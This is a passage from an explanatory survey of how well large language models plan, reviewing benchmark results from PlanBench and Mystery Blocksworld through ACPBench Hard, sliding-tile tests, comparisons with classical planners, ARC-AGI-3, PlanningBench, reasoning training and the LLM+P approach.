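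The language model outputs a list of actions, one per line. Another program translates the list back into PDDL, and a standard validator called VAL checks that each action is legal at the point where it occurs and that the goal holds at the end. Plans with unnecessary steps still count as correct. PlanBench also includes seven other kinds of test, such as finding an optimal plan, spotting the error in a faulty plan, and predicting the state that a sequence of actions leads to.

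In this version of Blocksworld, a hand moves a block in two actions, picking it up and putting it down. The main set has 600 tasks with three to five blocks. With five blocks, taking every tower apart and rebuilding needs at most eight moves, so no shortest plan has more than 16 actions. Five blocks and a hand have only 866 possible states, and a simple search can go through all of them in a fraction of a second.

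Mystery Blocksworld has the same tasks and rule structure but replaces the names of the actions and facts with misleading words. The table shows one task in both versions, with its shortest plan.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Red is on blue and yellow is on orange. Blue and orange are on the table. Red and yellow are clear. The hand is empty. | a craves b and d craves c. Planet b, planet c. Province a, province d. Harmony. |
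| Goal | Orange is on red. | c craves a. |
| Step 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Feast d from c |
| Step 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb d |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome c from a |

The prompt explains the new words. For example, attacking an object requires "province" and "planet" to be true of it and "harmony" to be true in general. This is the original rule that a hand can pick up a block only if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. A second obfuscated version uses random strings of letters and digits. Neither renaming affects a classical planner. Drew McDermott had introduced this kind of renaming into the planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowing the domain.

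### The results of 2022 and 2023

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) reports how OpenAI's models did on these tasks.

| Model | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery, misleading words | Mystery, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one solved example | 6% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one solved example | 34% | 14% | 4% | 2% |
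| GPT-4, no example | 35% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-4 averaged about 12% across the domains, and the obfuscated versions lowered that average. Of 50 people who each received one of the plain Blocksworld tasks, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan by themselves even in simple domains. Later models, beginning with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 2024, overturned that general conclusion. The early results are still useful because they show how a system that knows a lot about actions can fail to produce a plan.

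Several remedies helped less than people expected. Prompting GPT-4 to write out the state before and after every action left its score at 36% on plain Blocksworld and raised it to only 9% on the Mystery version. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved tasks raised its score from 1% to 20%, though Valmeekam and colleagues call this a limited effect.

GPT-4's faulty plans were useful for guiding search in Blocksworld. LPG, a classical planner that repairs a draft plan step by step, needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plan was a slightly worse starting point than an empty one. GPT-4 also solved 41 of 50 sampled Blocksworld tasks that it had previously failed when VAL reported the errors in each attempt, for up to 15 rounds. In the Mystery version, it solved 5 of 50.

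### Kambhampati's argument

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, attributes these results to what he calls "approximate retrieval". On this view, a language model rebuilds something that resembles the plans in its training data, word by word, and never searches for a plan that fits the task. The main evidence is the obfuscation test, which renames the actions but leaves the planning problem unchanged. Renaming makes similar text much harder to find, and GPT-4 went from solving 210 of 600 tasks to solving one. Newer models soon showed the same pattern. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, report that Claude 3 Opus, given no example, solved 59% of the plain tasks and none of the Mystery ones.

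A second argument is that a language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it produces, however hard the question is, whereas a search takes longer on harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that such a system can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 was not reliably better at tasks with short solutions. This fits the view that the model is retrieving plans, since retrieval should depend more on how familiar a task looks than on how many steps it takes.

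Kambhampati also explains why other researchers had reported success. Planning requires knowing about actions, such as what they need and what they change, and assembling them so that they don't interfere with each other. Language models are good at supplying the knowledge. But a list of steps for a wedding can look like a plan even if the deposit for the hall uses up the money for the caterer, and usually nobody checks. In many of the reported successes, the steps hardly interacted, or a person kept pointing out mistakes until the plan worked. Kambhampati therefore wants language models to propose ideas and outside programs to check them.

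A good reply to the argument about computation is that it applies only to producing a single word. A model that writes thousands of words before it answers can do more work on a harder problem and use the text to keep track of states it has already examined. Kambhampati and colleagues address this only in a footnote, where they say that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original task. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the resulting system isn't planning, and reasoning models later improved by working through problems in text before answering.

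The obfuscation test is also hard to interpret. It shows that GPT-4 relied on familiar names, but it also keeps the model from using what it knew about blocks, so the model has to learn an unfamiliar world from one page of text before it can plan. Even a system with a good search procedure would fail if it misread the rules. Misleading words such as "harmony" could add to the confusion, although GPT-4 did no better with random strings. The people in the 2023 study saw only the plain version, so the study doesn't show how much the new names would have hurt them.

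Kambhampati also counts gains from extra training as retrieval, arguing that training turns a planning problem into a memory problem. This describes amortized planning fairly well. However, the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues chose strong moves without search in positions that had never occurred before, and it would be odd to call that mere recall. In estimating how much computation planning takes, it matters more whether stored knowledge works on new tasks than whether the process counts as planning. GPT-4's stored knowledge clearly didn't work on Mystery Blocksworld.

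### Did the models lack a world model?

A low score on PlanBench could mean that a language model predicts the results of actions badly, or that it predicts them well but can't use the predictions to choose actions. Only the second would count against the claim that planning takes little extra work once a good world model exists.

PlanBench's prediction test suggests that GPT-4's difficulty lay at least partly in predicting the results of actions over several steps. Given a state and a legal sequence of actions in plain Blocksworld, GPT-4 described the resulting state correctly in 32% of cases, slightly less often than it produced a valid plan.

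Bad prediction explains only some of the failures. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under looser rules, where every action was always legal and no action made a fact false. Under these rules, a plan succeeds if it includes a step that produces each missing goal fact, in any order. About 39% of the plans still failed. They left out a step the goal needed, such as putting the orange block on the red one, and a mistake about which blocks were clear can hardly explain that. Roughly another quarter of the plans failed only under the real rules.

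*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) separates the parts of planning more carefully. It has 1,040 open-ended questions, ten for each of eight kinds in each of 13 PDDL domains, and programs that check the answers. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the 15 models tested. GPT-4o is an ordinary language model, and the other three are reasoning models.

| Question | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | GPT OSS 120B | o1-preview |
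|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every legal action | 25% | 5% | 0% | 44% |
| Describe what an action changes | 78% | 77% | 79% | 89% |
| Find the first illegal action in a plan | 62% | 53% | 70% | 26% |
| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | 54% | 52% | 5% | 46% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 32% | 24% | 68% | 66% |
| Name an action that can never become legal | 1% | 1% | 13% | 12% |
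| Name a fact that every plan must make true | 29% | 20% | 49% | 56% |
| Choose an action that starts a shortest plan | 55% | 36% | 78% | 80% |

The first two rows are direct tests of the world model. All four models were fairly good at predicting a single change, but small errors add up over a whole plan. If each prediction is right 89% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of eight is completely right only 39% of the time, or 14% if each prediction is right 78% of the time. *ProRAC* (2025) reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions in six domains, where GPT-4o scored 80–100% on next states but anywhere from 30% to 100% on checking whole plans.

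A program can list the legal actions with a simple loop, while choosing the first action of a shortest plan can require an enormous search. Yet o1-preview was much better at choosing the first action than at listing the legal ones. A classical planner couldn't show this pattern, because it has to generate the legal actions before it can compare them. The models apparently chose good actions in some other way, perhaps based on which ones looked useful for the goal. The scoring exaggerates the gap, since one missing or invented action makes a whole list wrong. With partial credit, o1-preview's score for listing actions would rise from 44% to 57%.

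Some of the low scores probably reflect the test conditions. Kokel and colleagues limited most answers to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and the GPT OSS models to 4,000, which leaves little room for a reasoning model to work through a state. They report that the higher limit did not improve performance, but it is surprising that a model that describes 79% of changes correctly would get every list of legal actions wrong. When o1-preview had to find the first illegal action, 86% of its wrong answers were off by exactly one position, so it may have understood many of the plans and miscounted.

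DeepSeek V3, another ordinary language model, did better when the prompt included the PDDL rules alongside the English description. Its score for describing changes rose from 76% to 88%, and its average over all eight kinds of question rose from 39% to 47%. The clearer statement of the world model helped, but most of the difficulty remained. Kokel and colleagues point out that anyone who has the PDDL rules could give them to a classical planner instead.

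### Single steps and the whole state space

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same questions to ask whether planning is one ability or several. In July 2026 they tested eleven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning, and in most cases also as agents that kept notes in files about the states they had visited.

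Huang and colleagues analyzed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and fits both to the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, overall, there are two abilities, and the chance of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The probabilities for the two parts multiply, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model is 2 points above a question's first difficulty and 2 points below its second, its chance of answering correctly is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. Even unlimited ability on the first part would raise that only to 12%.

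The first ability matters most for listing legal actions, predicting changes and checking plans, and the second for identifying which facts and actions are reachable and which facts no plan can avoid. Larger models were much better at the first ability but hardly better at the second, with regression coefficients on the logarithm of model size of 4.34 and 0.07. Step-by-step reasoning raised the first by 1.81 but lowered the second by 0.39, and keeping notes didn't help the second either.

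This split is relevant to the original claim because legal actions and next states make up the world model, whereas reachability has to be derived from it over many steps. Classical planners use facts about reachability to guide search, for example to avoid dead ends. If the finding holds, a language model can get better at predicting single steps without gaining much of the guidance that a search needs.

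In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B named an unreachable fact correctly in 57% of cases after step-by-step reasoning. The score rose to 70% when they gave the model a complete list of what was reachable. It fell to 35% when the model had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the program described the task wrongly or enumerated the wrong states. But in all 325 cases, across eight kinds of question, where the program's enumeration was right, the final answer was right too. A mechanical search was therefore enough once the model had written a correct world model in code. The complete list didn't help with every kind of question. For facts that every plan must make true, the score went from 54% to 52%.

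Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from a network's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. For next states, the classifiers were right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases they were right where the model's own answer was wrong. So the network often contained the information but didn't use it. For unavoidable facts and unreachable actions, the classifiers were right only about 58% of the time, which suggests that much of the information was missing, or at least that a simple classifier couldn't detect it.

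The evidence for two separate abilities is modest. With two abilities, the method predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% with one. It is also unclear whether the second ability stays flat in stronger systems, because Huang and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Kokel and colleagues found that o1-preview and GPT OSS 120B named unreachable facts roughly twice as often as GPT-4o, so some kinds of training may well improve this ability.

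### Sliding tiles without tools

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (November 2025) tested stronger models on whole plans. They used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame with one empty space until they are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer. Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 random puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a small Llama model from Meta. The models could not run code, and each answer could take up to 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes.

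GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles when the prompt explained a simple search method with three worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle under any prompt, and Llama solved none. The models often lost track of the board and made illegal moves. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% when it was given up to three more attempts from the last legal position and told what the error was and how long the shortest solution was. On average, each solved puzzle took it 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens, and its solution had 49 moves when 21 would have been enough.

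Schepanowski and Ling then had a program keep track of the board so that they could test planning separately. At every turn the model received the current position, the legal moves and its own previous move, and chose one move. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit but got only slightly closer to the goal.

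Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the board. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a correct world model was not enough, but the test was harsher than it looks because the model had to plan afresh every turn, without its previous plan or a list of the positions it had visited. A planner that always finds a shortest solution would still never return to an earlier position, but one that finds valid but roundabout solutions, as GPT-5-Thinking did, could choose a different route each turn and end up back where it started. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues had similar trouble finishing games it was winning.

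Schepanowski and Ling did not run an experiment that let the model keep its plan between turns, so their results don't show how much of the failure came from losing it. They also tested only one kind of puzzle and four models, which stronger ones have since replaced.

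## Reasoning models on planning tasks, from o1 to 2026

Before they answer, reasoning models write out long intermediate work in which they can try a step and backtrack if it is wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, did far better than GPT-4 on PlanBench, and later models have done much better still.

### o1-preview on PlanBench

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview within about a week of its release. On the 600 plain Blocksworld tasks, o1-preview solved 97.8%, while the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On Mystery Blocksworld, where misleading words replace the usual names, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while no ordinary model had reached 5%. The Mystery names might have leaked into the training data, so the researchers also made a new version with random strings as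 names. A longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), also tested Logistics tasks.

| Tasks | Solved by o1-preview | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 97.8% | 40 s |
| Blocksworld, misleading words | 52.8% | 83 s |
| Blocksworld, random strings | 37.3% | 111 s |
| Logistics | 94% | 84 s |
| Logistics, random strings | 52% | 167 s |

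Misread vocabulary can't fully explain why earlier models failed on the renamed tasks. GPT-4 solved only 10% of them even when the prompt included a key for translating the Mystery words back into ordinary ones. If it had been able to follow the key, it should have come close to its score on the plain tasks, about 35%.

The plain tasks need at most 16 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 110 larger tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. It solved 23.6% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Independent errors at a fixed rate per step would not produce such a steep fall. With a fixed rate, 97.8% success on ten-step plans would imply about 94% on thirty-step plans. The larger tasks also have far more possible states. The length of o1-preview's reasoning increased with the length of the plan only up to a point, and the researchers suspected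 that OpenAI had limited it.

The researchers also changed 100 of the small tasks so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview recognized 27 of these as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and gave a full but invalid plan for the other 54. When the tasks used random names, it recognized only 16% of the impossible ones and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. An exhaustive search can easily prove that tasks this small have no solution, but o1-preview apparently did not search that systematically.

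Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every task in the original sets on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. On plain Blocksworld, it was roughly 150 times faster than o1-preview. It cost practically nothing to run, while o1-preview cost 42 cents per task and GPT-4 less than 2 cents. A cheaper ordinary model paired with a program that checks its plans had already solved 82% of a sample of the plain Blocksworld tasks.

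### Language models against competition winners

Few of these weaknesses have lasted in the same form. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated May 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared the models with some of the best classical planners on much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps.

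Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains, and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not run a search program. The validator VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Two of them, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and the third, LAMA, is an older standard planner.

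For each domain, the table shows how many of the 45 tasks the best single planner and two of the models solved. "Renamed" means that all the names were replaced with random strings.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
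| Floortile (paint a pattern on a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (explore a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect tools and tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

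DecStar solved 227 tasks and LAMA solved 204. Among older language models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Neither solved any renamed tasks. DeepSeek R1 solved 157 plain tasks and 93 renamed ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any one of the three planners, but fewer than all three would have solved together. Taking the best planner's score in each domain gives a total of 253. On the plain tasks, the planners kept a clear lead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, and a small one in Transport.

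Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, a worker walks toward a gate, picking up spanners on the way to tighten the nuts there. Each spanner works only once and the worker can't turn back, so the obvious rule is to pick up all of them. LAMA solved only 15 of these tasks, probably because its search guidance comes largely from relaxation. Relaxation ignores that actions can make facts false, such as the fact that a spanner is usable, so one spanner seems to be enough for all the nuts. Wentworth's general method misleads the search here, while a language model can find the right rule by reading the task.

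In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often followed the simple method of taking every tower apart and rebuilding, so most of the difficulty lay in avoiding mistakes over hundreds of steps. Miconic has an equally simple method, carrying passengers to their floors one at a time. The models probably failed some tasks there because the plans were so long. The largest task has 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan has 1,438 steps, though GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. Sokoban has no such simple method, and Gemini solved only a third of those tasks, compared with about half for Scorpion Maidu.

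Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks after renaming, a drop of about 6%, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek R1. Prior knowledge may still have helped Gemini, because its reasoning shows that it consistently recognized four of the renamed domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure. For example, it identified a grid with objects to push as Sokoban.

Gemini lost seven tasks in the four domains it never recognized and a net seven in the domains it did recognize. If recognition explained most of its success, it should have lost far more in the unrecognized domains. Gemini could apparently plan from unfamiliar rules, which GPT-4 could hardly do even with five blocks.

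The test accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues left out optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan, and say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. In Blocksworld, a simple procedure can find a valid plan, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models handle the hardest part of the domain.

The planners also needed far less computation, typically solving a task within seconds on a single processor core. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for renamed tasks than for plain ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. These models have become better planners, but they still need a lot of computation each time they plan.

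### Changing the names step by step

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested the effect of names in finer steps. They took 40 small Blocksworld tasks and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the names of actions and facts with meaningless ones. Every version of a task had the same states, legal moves and shortest plans. A program ran each answer to check it.

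The share of valid plans was 67.5% (27 of 40 tasks) with the original names, then 62.5%, 47.5% and 37.5%, and finally 40.0% (16 tasks) with every name replaced. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last scores overlap slightly, at 52–80% and 26–55%.

The study appeared in October 2026, but it tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary language model from 2024, and limited its answers to 2,048 tokens. The results therefore don't apply to current reasoning models, but they help explain how older models failed. The model never refused to answer, but as more names changed, it produced more malformed actions and more actions that were illegal in the current state. This suggests that unfamiliar names made it worse at applying the rules, which are its world model for the task, and not only at choosing among legal moves.

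Debnath and colleagues also tried to predict the length of a task's shortest plan without solving the task. The best method was an old relaxation heuristic, which adds up the estimated number of actions needed to reach each goal fact. Its rank correlation with the true length averaged 0.931 across three domains, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A neural network they designed and trained for the purpose reached 0.400. The heuristic needs only the list of possible actions and no training, so for these small tasks the exact model provided a very good measure of difficulty with little extra effort.

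### ARC-AGI-3: finding the rules first

In all of these tests, the model receives the rules. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based puzzle games in which the player knows only which actions are available. It has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment and then plan with the world model it has built.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played the games in a test center, each seeing a game only once. At least two people solved each game, although many players failed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score squares the system's efficiency relative to people. If the human baseline is 20 actions, a system that needs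 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. Good play can earn up to 115% on a level, which makes up for an occasional poor one. An overall score of 100% roughly means that the system finished every level and needed no more actions than a typical successful person.

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which competes with the best planners when given the rules, scored 0.37%. This supports the view that building the world model is the harder part, but the comparison is rough because the games also require exploring and finding the goal, and the squared score makes slow progress look almost like none.

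ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of games played by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common failure was to notice what an action did but never work out how it fitted into the rules. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 learned within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out how to combine them to copy the target picture. The models also mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they won a level with a wrong theory. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, and the same mistake ruined its second level.

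GPT-5.5 often described the right idea but did not act on it, so not every failure came from a wrong model of the game. In a game based on mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect but kept returning to theories drawn from other games. The researchers could see its reasoning only in a separate test mode, so this part of the analysis does not come from its scored runs.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

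Results depend heavily on what the system retains between moves. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other setup, called a provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and software condenses the conversation when it becomes too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports recent scores in both setups. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra's scores from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize).

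| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2%. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning in memory, and it wrote a sixth as much.

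In Schepanowski and Ling's sliding-tile test, GPT-5-Thinking had to plan from scratch at every turn and always got stuck in a loop. Keeping earlier reasoning can triple a model's score in another kind of puzzle, so having to start over probably caused some of the failure here.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote its theory of each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which changes to make in which order. One plan, for a game with adjustable arms, read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small search programs for individual games and another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

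With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none", though it may still have planned in its visible notes. Once it could keep track of a game, extra reasoning before each move added at most about three percentage points. In the standard setup, raising the reasoning setting from "none" to the maximum increased the score from 35.2% to 62.7%, and the total bill fell from about $50,000 to $26,000.

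The games make planning easier in some ways, because nothing happens at random, there are few possible actions, and every game has a definite goal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but said the key open question is how robust this ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

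### Plans with many constraints

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that look more like office work. Its 467 test problems cover more than 30 kinds of planning, including staff rosters, hiring, delivery routes and power supply. Each prompt contains all the necessary information, and a checklist sets out the plan's requirements. Where possible, the problems have a single best solution, so a workable plan may not be enough.

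GPT-5.4 did best, meeting 92% of checklist items on average, but only 63% of its plans met every item. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 88% and 53%. These gaps are about what small, separate mistakes would produce. If a plan had an independent 92% chance of meeting each item, it would meet all of six items about 61% of the time and all of fifteen about 29%. GPT-5.4 met every item on 63% of problems with two to six items and on 40% of those with fifteen or more.

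About 66% of its failures came from wrong calculations or assignments, such as giving a job to someone who wasn't free. It left out a requirement in 15% and lost track of a changing situation in 11%. These tasks are more like scheduling than Sokoban, because the main problem is fitting many decisions together and actions rarely set off long chains of consequences.

The scores are also less certain than those from VAL, because another language model, GPT OSS 120B, judged the answers. It is probably weaker than the best models it judged and may have made mistakes. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the top-ranked models, so 63% is not the current limit.

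### Where the planning skill came from

GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the competition tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205. Somewhat better knowledge of blocks and elevators can't explain such a large jump. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training in reasoning was the likely cause. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers can be checked, usually several times each, and the training makes the reasoning that led to better answers more probable. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed in 2024 that o1 was trained this way and compared it to AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves.

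Newer models are harder to analyze because their developers changed several things at once. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller but better controlled experiment. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model further with reinforcement learning on just 300 of their planning problems, then tested it on other researchers' travel-planning tasks. The share of completely correct plans rose from 29% to 47% on TravelPlanner and from 51% to 58% on ChinaTravel. The model's average score on three tests of following complicated instructions also rose, from 39% to 46%, so it had learned something more general than how to solve those 300 problems.

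The results depended on which problems were used for training. An early batch of about 1,000, with looser standards for a good answer, brought no clear improvement and made the model worse at following general instructions. The researchers suspect that the model got too much credit for partly correct plans. Problems people wrote from scratch also helped less, raising the TravelPlanner score to 34%.

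Few developers publish enough to compare the compute used for reasoning training with that used for pretraining. DeepSeek, an exception, reported about 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining V3, the network behind R1, and about 147,000 for turning it into R1, which is between 5% and 6% as much. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4's reasoning at pretraining scale. Reasoning training can therefore be a small fraction of the total compute, but developers who want the strongest results may use far more.

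These results give a good deal of support to the view that planning requires little extra work once a good world model exists. On this reading, pretraining taught the network most of what it needed to know about actions and their effects, and comparatively brief practice taught it to use that knowledge. The resulting skill applied across domains and goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled eight domains, including four that it apparently didn't recognize under their new names, whereas a MuZero program trained on Go can't run an elevator. The early ARC-AGI-3 results also fit this view, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did very badly when it had to work out the rules for itself.

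The other reading is that the training was itself a compute-heavy form of planning. A model that repeatedly attempts thousands of problems and learns from the attempts that work is doing a kind of amortized planning, much as AlphaGo Zero did in its practice games. Even after this training, the model may need tens of thousands of tokens for a task that a classical planner finishes in seconds. The figure of 5% to 6% for R1 also understates how much of the training went into planning if pretraining taught planning too, which seems likely because human text is full of plans, proofs and worked solutions.

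It is also unclear whether reasoning training mainly improved the planning or the predictions. GPT-4 often mispredicted the result of several moves, so a model that learned to track states carefully would produce more valid plans without choosing actions any better. In a rough comparison from Kokel and colleagues' ACPBench Hard, V3 correctly described the effects of single actions 76% of the time and R1 77%, which suggests that the extra training barely changed one-step prediction. However, the test's tight limit on answers left R1 little room to reason, and the question did not require tracking a state through a long plan.

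In either case, reasoning training adjusted the same network that makes the predictions. It did not produce the short, hand-written search program that Ruthenis imagined, or any separate planner that a developer could remove or connect to a different model.

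## Language models that write the world model for a separate planner

Some researchers have a language model write the facts and rules of a task in a formal language, then use a separate, standard search program to find the plan. This is the most direct test of the claim that planning is easy with a good world model, because the search program already exists and anyone can read the model it searches.

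### From a paragraph of text to a plan

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built from GPT-4 and the classical planner Fast Downward. In one task, five blocks start in a single tower, in the order b1, b2, b4, b3, b5 from the table up. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b4 on b1 and b3 on b5. When GPT-4 planned by itself, it gave six moves, but the fourth was illegal because it put b2 on b5, which already had b3 on top.

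In LLM+P, GPT-4 only translates the description into PDDL. For this task, a correct translation includes:

```
(:init (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2) (on b3 b4)
       (on b5 b3) (clear b5) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b4 b1) (on b3 b5)))
```

A person has already written the rules for moving blocks in a second file. Fast Downward reads both files and returns twelve actions, which amount to GPT-4's six moves except that b2 goes to the table. GPT-4 then translates the plan back into English.

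On its first attempt at the translation, GPT-4 left out the fact that b1 was on the table and used an invented name, "empty". After it saw one worked example, it produced a file that the planner could solve. Without an example, the system solved no tasks in any of the seven domains tested. The table shows success rates with an example, for 20 tasks per domain. In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 proposes possible next steps, judges them itself and searches among them.

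| Domain | GPT-4 alone, any valid plan | Tree of Thoughts, any valid plan | LLM+P, any valid plan | LLM+P, shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mix cocktails) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Floortile | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (carry objects between rooms) | 50% | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| Storage (move crates) | 25% | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Termes (build towers) | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
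| Tyreworld (change flat tires) | 15% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

In total, LLM+P solved 97 of the 140 tasks, GPT-4 alone solved 24 and Tree of Thoughts solved 5. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the last two columns don't depend on GPT-4's skill as a planner. In Barman, Fast Downward found a valid plan for every task, so the world model in the PDDL files must have been good enough. With the same world model, it succeeded on only 20% of tasks when it had to find a shortest plan within 200 seconds.

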